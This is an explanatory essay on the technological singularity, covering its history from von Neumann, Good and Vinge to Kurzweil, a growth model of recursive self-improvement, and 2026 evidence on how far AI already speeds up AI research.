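# The singularity as forecast and as belief: its role in the AI community and how to handle disagreement about it

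## What the singularity claim says and where it came from

The technological singularity, usually called "the singularity", is a predicted period in which change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) becomes so fast that human affairs can no longer continue as they were. In the best-known version, AI systems design better AI systems, each round takes less time than the last, and machines soon far exceed human ability. Mathematicians and science-fiction writers discussed the idea for decades before it became a common topic at AI companies. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said the singularity had arrived.

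Some people treat the singularity as a forecast, open to evidence. Critics say it functions as a faith for many who expect it. Here, "believers" are people who think the singularity is likely this century, and "sceptics" are people who doubt it. Neither term implies bad reasoning. The people who made the singularity famous did not all claim the same thing, so it helps to know what they claimed before judging between these views.

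### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The expectation of runaway progress is older than the word "singularity". *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), a study of the historical assumptions behind AI forecasts, describes how the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904. He later applied the law to thought and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

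The word "singularity" comes from an obituary of the mathematician John von Neumann, who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be leading to "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. The remark is one sentence in a memoir of nearly fifty pages, recalled by Ulam rather than written by von Neumann, and it does not mention machine intelligence. In *Can We Survive Technology?*, a 1955 essay for Fortune, von Neumann worried that the industrial revolution had run out of geographical and political room to expand into.

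The British statistician I. J. Good supplied the mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, usually cited as 1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors often quote this claim without the proviso. Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine in the twentieth century, and he wanted it built. His paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent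 machine."

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, made "singularity" the name of the idea. In a January 1983 column for the magazine *Omni*, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own. He called the transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Part of his concern was about writing fiction. Anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead, he wrote, needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible. In a 2001 interview, he said that he and von Neumann both thought the outcome unknowable, but that he attributed this to technology creating something smarter than people, while von Neumann attributed it to technological progress in general.

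A decade after the column, Vinge (1993) presented *The Coming Technological Singularity* at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He predicted that humans would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He described four possible routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up", people closely coupled to computers, and biological improvements to the human brain. A friend had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been promising such things for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, a window that has not yet closed. He argued by analogy with evolution that the change would be fast. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" simulations in their heads. A machine that ran such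 simulations faster still would open a similar gap between itself and us.

Vinge also described what the world would look like if he was wrong. Hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody could automate the complex design work that keeps it rising. Machines would be very powerful, but nothing would ever "wake up". People would probably see a golden age that was also an end of progress.

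The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a wide public with his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. As Fisher and Severini describe it, his "law of accelerating returns" has two steps. First, any single technology grows exponentially for a while and then levels off, tracing an S-curve. Second, each technology builds on the ones before it, and the successive S-curves grow steeper, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil traces this pattern from the Big Bang through life, brains and tools to the mid-2040s, when he expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse. He has called that outcome our "destiny". The argument depends mainly on the second step. A successor has appeared each time in the past, which is evidence that another will, but this falls well short of establishing a law of nature.

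### Three meanings of one word

Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that Kurzweil, Good and Vinge each stand for a different meaning of "singularity".

Kurzweil uses "singularity" to mean steady acceleration, in which no particular moment has to be special. He argues that change speeds up because each technology helps create the next, so people who judge the future by their own recent past will underestimate how much will change. In the strong form of this view, the curves of technological progress are smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive.

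Good's meaning, the intelligence explosion, does involve a special moment, when machines become able to do the work that improves machines, so that each improvement helps produce the next. The philosopher Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, separates this from a "speed explosion", the idea that shows most clearly where the mathematical name comes from. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of design work, and computers of human level take over the designing. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … never exceeds 4, so in theory speed becomes infinite within four years. Chalmers grants that physics would stop this long before infinity, but argues that the physical limits probably lie far above the human brain.

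Many believers in the singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no singular point. The AI researcher Walsh (2016) illustrates the difference with two functions in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*. Each doubling of 1/(1 − *t*) takes half as long as the one before, and the function grows without limit as *t* approaches 1, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. The function 2<sup>*t*</sup> takes the same time for every doubling and is finite at every date. Walsh adds that the shape of the curve depends on how intelligence is measured, since exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale.

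Vinge used "singularity" to mean a horizon beyond which prediction fails. To predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and by the same reasoning nobody can predict what a mind far more intelligent than ours will do. This claim is about the limits of forecasters, so it would hold even if the superhuman mind had arrived slowly.

In their mild forms the three ideas support one another, but Yudkowsky noticed that the strong forms conflict. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to describe the year 2099. But if Vinge is right, nobody can predict a world with superhuman minds in it, and if Good is right, progress will have outpaced the old trend long before then. Evidence for one meaning is therefore not always evidence for another. Ten more years of steady exponential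 progress would fit Kurzweil's view but leave open whether Good's loop ever closes. Altman's announcement described the transition as an exponential curve without a single decisive tipping point, which fits the first meaning. Such a curve alone would not have been enough for Vinge, who considered superhuman intelligence essential.

### Six claims

Each meaning of "singularity" combines several claims. Chalmers recommends writing a speculative argument out as premises, so that readers can see exactly what an opponent has to deny. His three premises are that there will be human-level AI, that it will soon lead to AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and that this will soon lead to superintelligence. A longer list is more useful for the wider dispute, since much of it is about what the change would mean for people.

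1. People can build human-level AI, that is, AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Many sources call it artificial general intelligence (AGI).
2. Such AI can do AI research.
3. The resulting progress accelerates for a sustained period.
4. It ends far above human ability within years, in superintelligence: AI far more capable than any person in nearly every cognitive field.
5. People become obsolete.
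6. This is inevitable, or good, or demands devotion.

The first four claims are empirical because each describes something that will or will not happen, though they may be hard to test in advance. Claim 1 has drawn philosophical objections, such as John Searle's argument that a machine could behave as we do without understanding. Chalmers sets these aside by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. A system with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it understood them.

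Claim 2 does not follow from claim 1 as easily as it seems to. Walsh distinguishes being good at a task from being able to get better at it. He observed in 2016 that deep learning had made computers far better at recognising speech, but that the improvements to deep learning itself had come from people.

Claim 3 concerns the shape of the curve, and a system could improve itself forever without satisfying it. Walsh points out that if each generation gains only half as much as the one before, the total never exceeds double the starting level. The speed explosion relies on the same arithmetic, a shrinking series with a finite sum, but it has the opposite outcome because the time between doublings shrinks, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

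Claim 4 also specifies how capable AI will become and how soon. Chalmers allows decades for each step after human-level AI, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. A person could accept his argument on the slower schedule and still reject claim 4 as stated.

Because these claims form a chain, confidence in the whole should be lower than confidence in the parts. Someone who gives claim 1 a probability of 80 per cent, and each of the next three 80 per cent if the previous one holds, should give the full sequence about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). This calculation covers only one route to superhuman machines, and people might also build them by their own slow efforts, without any acceleration.

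Claim 5 mixes fact with value. Whether machines will do all paid work better and more cheaply than people is a factual question. But "obsolete" describes tools that have lost their use, so calling people obsolete assumes that their place in the world depends on being useful. People kept playing chess after Deep Blue beat the world champion. Good made a narrower claim, that his machine would make people unnecessary as inventors.

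Claim 6 is mostly a value judgement rather than a forecast. The word "inevitable" does sound like a forecast, and Vinge defended it by arguing that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that a country which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. That is a testable generalisation about governments and firms, but he allowed no exceptions, writing that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in deadly fear of it. Fisher and Severini call this the "strong" position and contrast it with a "weak" one, which they find in the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that the transformation is likely but not guaranteed. The weak position is more convincing. Chalmers qualifies each of his premises with "absent defeaters", meaning things like a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban, and he concedes that nothing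 internal to AI can rule these out. Claims 1 to 4 could all be correct about what the technology allows, and people could still prevent the singularity. Whether it is "good" or "demands devotion" is a judgement about what to value and how to live, which no measurement of an AI system could settle.

Well-known writers on the subject accept some of the six claims and reject others. In 2016 Walsh expected superhuman AI within thirty or forty years, so he accepted claim 1 and more, but he denied claim 3. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him, and he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at somewhat over one half. He defended the step from there to superintelligence but left open whether the result would be good or bad. Vinge expected the whole technical sequence and thought it inevitable, but he did not call it good. He named human extinction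 and immortality as possible outcomes, and ended by doubting that the categories of good and evil would apply. I. J. Good called it "more probable than not" rather than inevitable, but thought human survival depended on it.

### A claim and the way someone holds it

The singularity can be both a forecast and a belief, though people often ask which of the two it is. A forecast is a claim about what will happen. Belief, in this sense, is a commitment, which means holding a view wholly or partly for reasons other than evidence, such as hope, loyalty, income or moral purpose. A person can hold a forecast as a commitment, and can also hold a claim that sounds very unscientific as a hypothesis.

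Good did the latter. According to Gizmodo, he assigned a small positive probability to the existence of God so that he could learn from new data if any arose. Bayes's rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, multiplies the starting probability by a factor for how well the evidence fits, so a starting probability of zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. Good therefore left a religious claim open to revision. An engineer, by contrast, might hold claim 3, a dry statement about growth rates, because a career or a hope of escaping death depends on it.

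The same goes for sceptics. Walsh quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker: "There is not the slightest reason to believe in a coming singularity." Among other reasons, Pinker points out that the domed cities and commuter jet-packs futurists once promised never arrived. However strong or weak these reasons are, a reader can't tell from the quotation whether they are why he holds his view.

The same person often treats the singularity as both a forecast and a belief, and readers can find passages in Vinge that support classing him under either science or religion. He treated it as a forecast when he gave dates and described the signs that would show it was failing. *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, his list of his own essays, includes a 2007 talk called "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?" But in the 1993 essay he also assured readers that no government could stop the process,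 and he closed by endorsing the physicist Freeman Dyson's remark that God is what mind becomes once it has passed beyond our comprehension.

Yudkowsky complained in 2007 about people who had learned none of the three meanings of "singularity" and dismissed the subject as "geek religion". He had a point, because describing the believers, even accurately, does not change how likely claims 1 to 4 are. But even if an argument for an intelligence explosion is sound, the people who repeat it may have come to believe its conclusion for other reasons.

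## The part that can be tested: does AI progress speed itself up?

Claims 2 to 4 describe a process that people can model and partly measure: AI takes over AI research, progress accelerates, and superintelligence follows within years. Most of the dispute is about claim 3, the acceleration. Better AI can speed up progress by doing more research, but researchers tend to make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Economists had equations for these opposing effects long before anyone had figures from AI companies to put into them, and most of those figures date from 2026.

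### The growth model

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from a model that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 for research of any kind. Let *A* be the level of AI. One way to measure it is by the efficiency of the software: if a company needs only a third of the computing power ("compute") to train an equally good model, *A* has tripled. Let *g* be the yearly growth rate of *A*, and let *R* be research effort, meaning the researchers' work and the compute they use for experiments. Then

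*g* = *c* × *A*<sup>−β</sup> × *R*<sup>λ</sup>

where *c* is a constant. The exponent β describes how fast progress gets harder. If β is 0.5, the same effort yields half as much growth once *A* has quadrupled. The exponent λ describes how well extra effort pays. If λ is 0.5, a lab has to quadruple its research effort to double its growth rate, perhaps because researchers duplicate one another's work or wait for the same computers.

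When people do all the research, *R* does not depend on *A*, and growth slows unless labs keep hiring. But *R* grows with *A* when AI does the research. In the simplest case, *R* is proportional to *A*, so *g* is proportional to *A*<sup>λ−β</sup>.

The feedback strength, *r* = λ/β, compares the two exponents. When *A* doubles, the extra research effort multiplies its growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, and the extra difficulty divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. If *r* is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If *r* is 1, the two effects cancel and *A* grows exponentially. If *r* is below 1, AI keeps improving, but each doubling takes longer than the last. In Chalmers's speed explosion, λ − β equals 1, so every doubling takes half as long as the last.

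The table shows what happens when *A* starts at 1 and grows at an initial rate of 1 a year.

| Level of AI after | λ − β = +0.2 (*r* above 1) | λ − β = 0 (*r* = 1) | λ − β = −0.2 (*r* below 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.05 | 2.72 | 2.49 |
| 2 years | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 3 years | 98 | 20 | 10.5 |
| 4 years | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |

If λ − β is +0.2, *A* becomes infinite after five years, which is a mathematical singularity. Physical limits would prevent this, and λ and β may not stay constant.

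After one year, the accelerating curve is only 12 per cent above the exponential one, and the slowing curve is 8 per cent below it. No existing measure of AI progress is precise enough to tell them apart, so informed people can disagree in good faith about which curve progress is following. By the fourth year, the highest figure is about 165 times the lowest. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likewise warns that in forecasts, small changes in acceleration can make dramatic differences to when things happen.

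The model needs one adjustment to fit the present, because people still do part of the work and research effort therefore rises by less than AI does. If a 1 per cent rise in *A* raises *R* by only *m* per cent, the feedback strength becomes *r* = *m*λ/β. Much of the disagreement about the evidence is about the size of *m*.

### Harder ideas and more researchers

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad makes the most careful case against claim 3. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but doubts that their intelligence will then grow at an accelerating rate for long enough to leave people far behind.

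Thorstad's main empirical argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first and the wait between catches gets longer. The best-known measurement comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and co-authors, who studied research productivity, the progress that a given amount of effort yields. In semiconductors it fell eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chip makers kept Moore's law going only by putting in far more labour and capital. Thorstad finds the same pattern elsewhere. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. He adds that AI researchers could not escape the problem, because it comes from the dwindling supply of easy ideas rather than from any lack of skill.

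These figures are good evidence that β is above zero, which many believers accept, but they do not show whether *r* is above 1. One reader pointed out in a comment on *Summary*, an outline of Thorstad's paper posted to the Effective Altruism Forum, that progress can accelerate even though each doubling is harder than the last, as long as research effort grows faster than the difficulty. The reader granted that Thorstad does not deny this in the paper.

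The semiconductor figures illustrate the commenter's point. When growth is steady, λ/β equals the growth rate of *A* divided by the growth rate of *R*. Doubling every two years for forty-three years multiplies a chip's transistor count by about three million, while research effort rose about eighteen-fold. The logarithm of three million is about five times the logarithm of eighteen, so λ/β for chips is about 5. If chips had done their own research in proportion to their transistor counts, Moore's law would have accelerated steeply.

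Chips do not do this, and Thorstad's case is stronger here. He argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In the model, *m* could be small enough to cancel a high λ/β.

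The commenter leaves "intelligence" out of the argument and counts research labour instead. If investment makes the equivalent of a researcher's working year cheaper fast enough, the amount of research can explode, however anyone measures intelligence. This seems right for one kind of progress. Once AI can replace a researcher, software that halves the computing power each copy needs lets a lab run twice as many copies on the same computers, and *m* is then close to 1. But the answer assumes all of claim 2, and it gives a reason to expect a great many minds, not minds far above the human level.

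Thorstad also expects bottlenecks. If a tenth of a process cannot be sped up, the whole process can become at most ten times faster, however fast the rest runs. Hardware seems an obvious bottleneck, since faster chips require mines, factories and power stations. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) consider a loop that avoids this problem, in which AI systems that can do all of AI research improve AI software, and the improved software is then used to make further improvements.

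Even that loop needs computers for experiments. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, calculate what happens if AI multiplies the researchers but not the compute. If compute accounts for about two-thirds of research productivity, only the remaining third responds to better AI, which cuts *r* to about a third of its value, below 1. The result depends on how well clever researchers can make do with fewer experiments, which nobody has measured well. Cunningham and colleagues report that two economists tried to estimate this from changes in relative prices, but the results were inconclusive.

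These arguments reflect a disagreement about the burden of proof. Thorstad thinks that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence, because many things grow explosively for a while and then level off. A well-known 1960 model extrapolated world population growth to an infinite population by 2026, but the United Nations now expects population to flatten out at around 11 billion by 2100. The commenter replied that economic growth has itself sped up over the long run, so a forecast that it will keep doing so is hardly extraordinary. Both have a point, but the population example weakens the reply, because population growth also sped up for a long time before that pattern broke within decades.

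Thorstad is most persuasive about the arguments philosophers have offered for claim 3. Chalmers supports his step from human-level AI to superintelligence by observing that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a large difference in what they designed, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single example from the earliest days of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. The comparison also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but did not invent the computer.

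Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a model in which intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. To get this result, Bostrom assumes that the effort needed for each additional unit of intelligence falls in inverse proportion to the system's power. In the growth model, this means setting β to zero, so that percentage gains never get harder. Bloom's figures are direct evidence against this assumption, but they don't rule out the weaker one that *r* is above 1.

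### How much AI research AI already does

Claim 2 is easier to check than claim 3. Walsh wrote in 2016 that the improvements to deep learning had come from people. There were already a few exceptions then, and there are many more now. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, mentions AI finding better methods for training neural networks (2016), designing a more efficient way to multiply matrices (2022), and writing code for new AI systems and running experiments to improve them (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the change inside one company, where people wrote the code themselves until 2023, then began to copy short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used agents that write and edit entire files.

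Whether this counts as "recursive self-improvement" depends on the definition. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, notes that some people use the term for any feedback from AI into AI research. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without any human help. By the loosest definition it has already happened, so a believer and a sceptic who disagree about whether it has begun may still agree on all the facts.

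Anthropic has tried to measure claim 2 directly by graphing how large a part its AI model, Claude, plays in the company's own research tasks. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam calls the result impressive but points out that, although Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks, it completed none of them autonomously.

Naam's stronger evidence comes from OpenAI, which published how often its models finish internal research tasks without human intervention. They succeeded on only 86 per cent of tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. Over the first seven months of 2026, they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks about 15 minutes long, and July was no better than the average.

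That is far below what benchmarks suggest. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert would need, that a model completes at a given success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that METR combined tasks ranging from a few seconds to a full working day so that one scale could cover very weak and very strong models. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from the spring of 2026, had a horizon of three hours at an 80 per cent success rate. For a later OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, Naam extrapolated a horizon of four hours from its benchmark scores, about sixteen times the 15 minutes in OpenAI's own data.

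Part of the gap arises because the tasks differ, as Naam acknowledges. The choice of success rate also matters. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, that model's horizon in December 2025 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent. METR's range for the 50 per cent figure extended beyond 20 hours, though METR thought the upper end was probably noise from limited data. A researcher who can check the result and try again may care most about the longer horizon. But a fully automated process with hundreds of linked steps needs a success rate much higher than 80 per cent, so the short horizons at high success rates are a serious obstacle.

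OpenAI's data are therefore evidence against the strong form of claim 2, in which AI does research without people, but much weaker evidence against the idea that AI speeds up research as an assistant. Anthropic has also compared Claude's decisions about AI research with those of its researchers. Cunningham and colleagues report that Mythos Preview beat the humans 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for models released in 2025. If that result holds up, it is important, because sceptics often say that judging what to try next will be the hardest part of research for AI.

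Spending on AI assistance has also jumped. In a chart from OpenAI that Willison (2026) reproduced, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rises from near zero in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. This shows that researchers find the agents useful, or at least that their employer is willing to pay for them. But a lab could spend heavily on agents without getting better models any sooner.

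### Has progress sped up?

Until the autumn of 2026, a sceptic could reasonably say that all this help had not sped up progress. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of acceleration yet. Two months later METR published the most detailed evidence so far on claim 3. Its researchers had worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with access to internal data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff.

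Their measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score from the research institute Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

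Earlier estimates were lower. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz recalls that the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier, put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not yet released. This partly explains why Naam saw no acceleration. Someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue that the pace had not changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos.

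Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several weaknesses that METR acknowledged in its estimate. METR's overall range for the acceleration, 1.3 to 3 times, is wider than the statistical interval. The index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate real improvement. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more remarkable than it is. The estimate could also be too low if automating more research tasks speeds progress up further.

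Outsiders cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, defended the cuts in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. His reason is plausible, but the cuts mean that readers have to rely on METR's judgement.

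The report also includes a much larger estimate from informal polls, in which Anthropic employees with access to the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because the employees put little thought into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Even if every answer was accurate, the company's models were improving only about twice as fast.

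The doubling supports claim 2 in its weaker form and is the best evidence yet that the acceleration in claim 3 has started, but it does not establish that *r* is above 1. Suppose AI assistants suddenly quadruple a lab's research effort, and λ is 0.5. The pace of progress doubles, whatever the value of β. It then keeps rising if *r* is above 1, but falls as new ideas get harder to find if *r* is below 1. Because the initial jump is the same in either case, the next few years of measurements matter more than the jump itself.

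### Estimating the feedback strength

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether AI progress can sustain its own acceleration if human labour and compute stay fixed. Their calculation has three parts, corresponding to λ/β and the two steps that make up *m*.

To estimate λ/β, they compare growth rates, as in the semiconductor example. The efficiency of AI software has roughly tripled each year, and so have research staff and the compute for experiments, so the ratio is about 1. They then look at how much the models improve when the software gets better. On the Epoch index, each tenfold gain in efficiency or compute adds about 15 points, or 6.5 points for each unit on the natural logarithmic scale that their model uses.

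Nobody has properly measured the last step, how much a more capable model adds to research effort. The authors therefore calculate how large this effect would have to be for acceleration to sustain itself. Given the other values, each additional point on the index must raise research effort by at least 15 per cent. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8.

For comparison, they use the sixteen-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. Engineers at Anthropic estimated in 2026 that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out to a gain of about 9 per cent per point. That puts *r* at a little under 0.6, not far below the threshold.

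The authors think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. With those figures, the same calculation gives 2 to 4 per cent per point, and an *r* between about 0.14 and 0.28. The feedback would then have to be roughly four to seven times stronger to sustain itself. Naam estimates five to ten times.

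But averages over a year and a half can hide a rising trend. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so *r* is probably increasing. Their paper also predates METR's report on Anthropic. In a note accompanying an earlier version, two of the paper's authors wrote that they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration, because none of the evidence for bottlenecks is overwhelming. METR's later work inside Anthropic also found no sign of a major bottleneck over the next twelve months, though the team changed its view several times during the investigation and had little confidence in this conclusion.

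Other economists are more doubtful. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises work by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, who find that progress has accelerated but that each unit of it costs more than the last. They conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees. AI went from failing at simple sums in 2023 to solving a famous open problem in mathematics in 2026, and he thinks AI research is similar enough to mathematics for the same to happen there. He argues that persistent effort can still produce many easy discoveries in both fields. But a proof is either correct or not, and a computer can often check it in minutes, whereas it may take weeks of expensive computing to find out whether a new way of training large models works.

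Progress could also accelerate because better AI earns money, which buys more chips. *r* leaves this out, since all these estimates hold compute fixed. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. This loop is slower than one that runs through software because it requires building data centres, which local opposition can stop. At least twenty American projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. In the long run, investment in AI also cannot grow faster than the economy that pays for it.

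### From faster research to superintelligence

Claim 4 requires more than an *r* above 1. The acceleration also has to last and reach abilities other than the ones that drive it.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a burst of growth could end. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each take half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the other still needs as much compute as before, so overall efficiency can at most double. Some improvements also have a ceiling. Code that already uses 50 per cent of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Progress might therefore come in bursts, with each ending when AI has exhausted the gains in the work it is good at and the next starting when it learns to do another part.

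Software can also improve faster than the hardware it needs. There is evidence that many past improvements in algorithms helped mainly on models that used a great deal of compute. If automated researchers discovered years' worth of such improvements at once, a lab could not benefit fully from them until it had built the computers to use them.

A different worry is that AI might become extraordinarily good at AI research and little else. The feedback loop requires only narrow capabilities, such as writing efficient code and improving test scores. Computers can check such work automatically, so AI can practise it millions of times. Cunningham and colleagues think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in these narrow areas than across all areas, at least in the near term. Naam agrees that narrow superintelligence is coming, and says it already exists in games like chess. He notes that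 even the most powerful models need far more training data than people do and still fail at tasks people find easy.

The industry's default view is that general superintelligence will arrive soon after AI research is automated. Reed's central argument in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is that this may not follow, because a system that keeps getting better at the goals its designers can measure need not improve at the things they cannot measure.

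Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes the believers' optimistic scenario, in which AI first automates research on itself. Within months it produces its own training data and practice environments, and discovers a way of learning that needs as few examples as a person does. The scenario depends on that discovery, which would let AI pick up other kinds of work quickly with only a little data from the real world. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, so training without human examples can work when the rules are clear. It is much less certain that this would work for running a company or treating a patient, where nobody can write down the rules or replay the outcome a million times.

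People also disagree about how long claim 4 requires acceleration to last. In the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, Thorstad explained that he insists on a sustained period because accelerating growth that ends too soon would resemble world population growth between 1800 and 2000, which was impressive but not a break in history. One reader thought a few days might be enough, because what matters is when people stop being the most intelligent agents and lose control of their future.

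The growth model gives some support to the view that AI could advance a long way without an explosion. With λ − β at +0.2 and the starting values used earlier, AI improves a thousandfold in under four years. When *r* is exactly 1, it takes about seven. With λ − β at −0.2, where each doubling is slower than the last, it takes fifteen. A thousandfold gain in efficiency is not the same as a thousandfold gain in ability, and the starting rate is only an assumption. But a sceptic who is right about claim 3 could still live to see machines that far exceed people at most things. Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, expects roughly that. He is agnostic about the explosion but thinks the AI of 2040 will look godlike either way.

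## Who predicts what, and how the predictions have fared

Noah Smith's 2040 is one of many dates people have predicted for human-level AI, superintelligence or the singularity, and several of the older ones have passed. Forecasts should change when the evidence does, and researchers have looked for signs that they instead vary with the forecaster's age, profession or hopes.

### Dates that have come due

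Henry Adams predicted a "straight line to infinity" by 2025, but no measured trend has become vertical. I. J. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine would probably be built in the twentieth century. None was, but one miss at slightly better than even odds is only weak evidence that he was a poor forecaster.

In 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. By 2023 nobody had created it, but the forecast was worded loosely enough that a defender could say the means existed and only needed more work. Vinge also said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030. He named a levelling-off of hardware in the early 2000s as a sign that the forecast was failing, but this did not clearly happen, since transistor counts were still climbing two decades later.

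Kurzweil's two main predictions are still unresolved. He predicts that a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a machine has to convince judges in conversation that it is a person, by 2029, and he puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, usually quoted as 2045. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, treat the 2029 prediction as checkable as worded, but the result may depend on how long the judges can ask questions and how skilled they are. A pass would support claim 1, that people can build human-level AI. It would be only weak evidence for the 2045 date, because Kurzweil expects human and artificial intelligence to fuse by then, which a conversation cannot test.

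None of the predicted dates that have already passed was right. This is weaker evidence against the singularity than it seems, because even if the singularity is coming, every date before it will be wrong. It is much better evidence against trusting any particular date. Armstrong and Sotala point out that experts judge best when they find out quickly whether they were right, and people who forecast human-level AI get almost no such feedback.

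### Do people predict what would save them?

One popular explanation for the dates is that forecasters hope to live to see them. In 2007 Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, proposed that people predict a technology they welcome will arrive at the latest date that still falls within their own lifetime. He called this the Maes–Garreau law. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* traces the idea to Pattie Maes of MIT, who collected public predictions of when people would be able to upload their minds to computers and found that the dates matched the years in which the predictors would turn seventy. But Kelly heard this account from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, and nobody kept the data.

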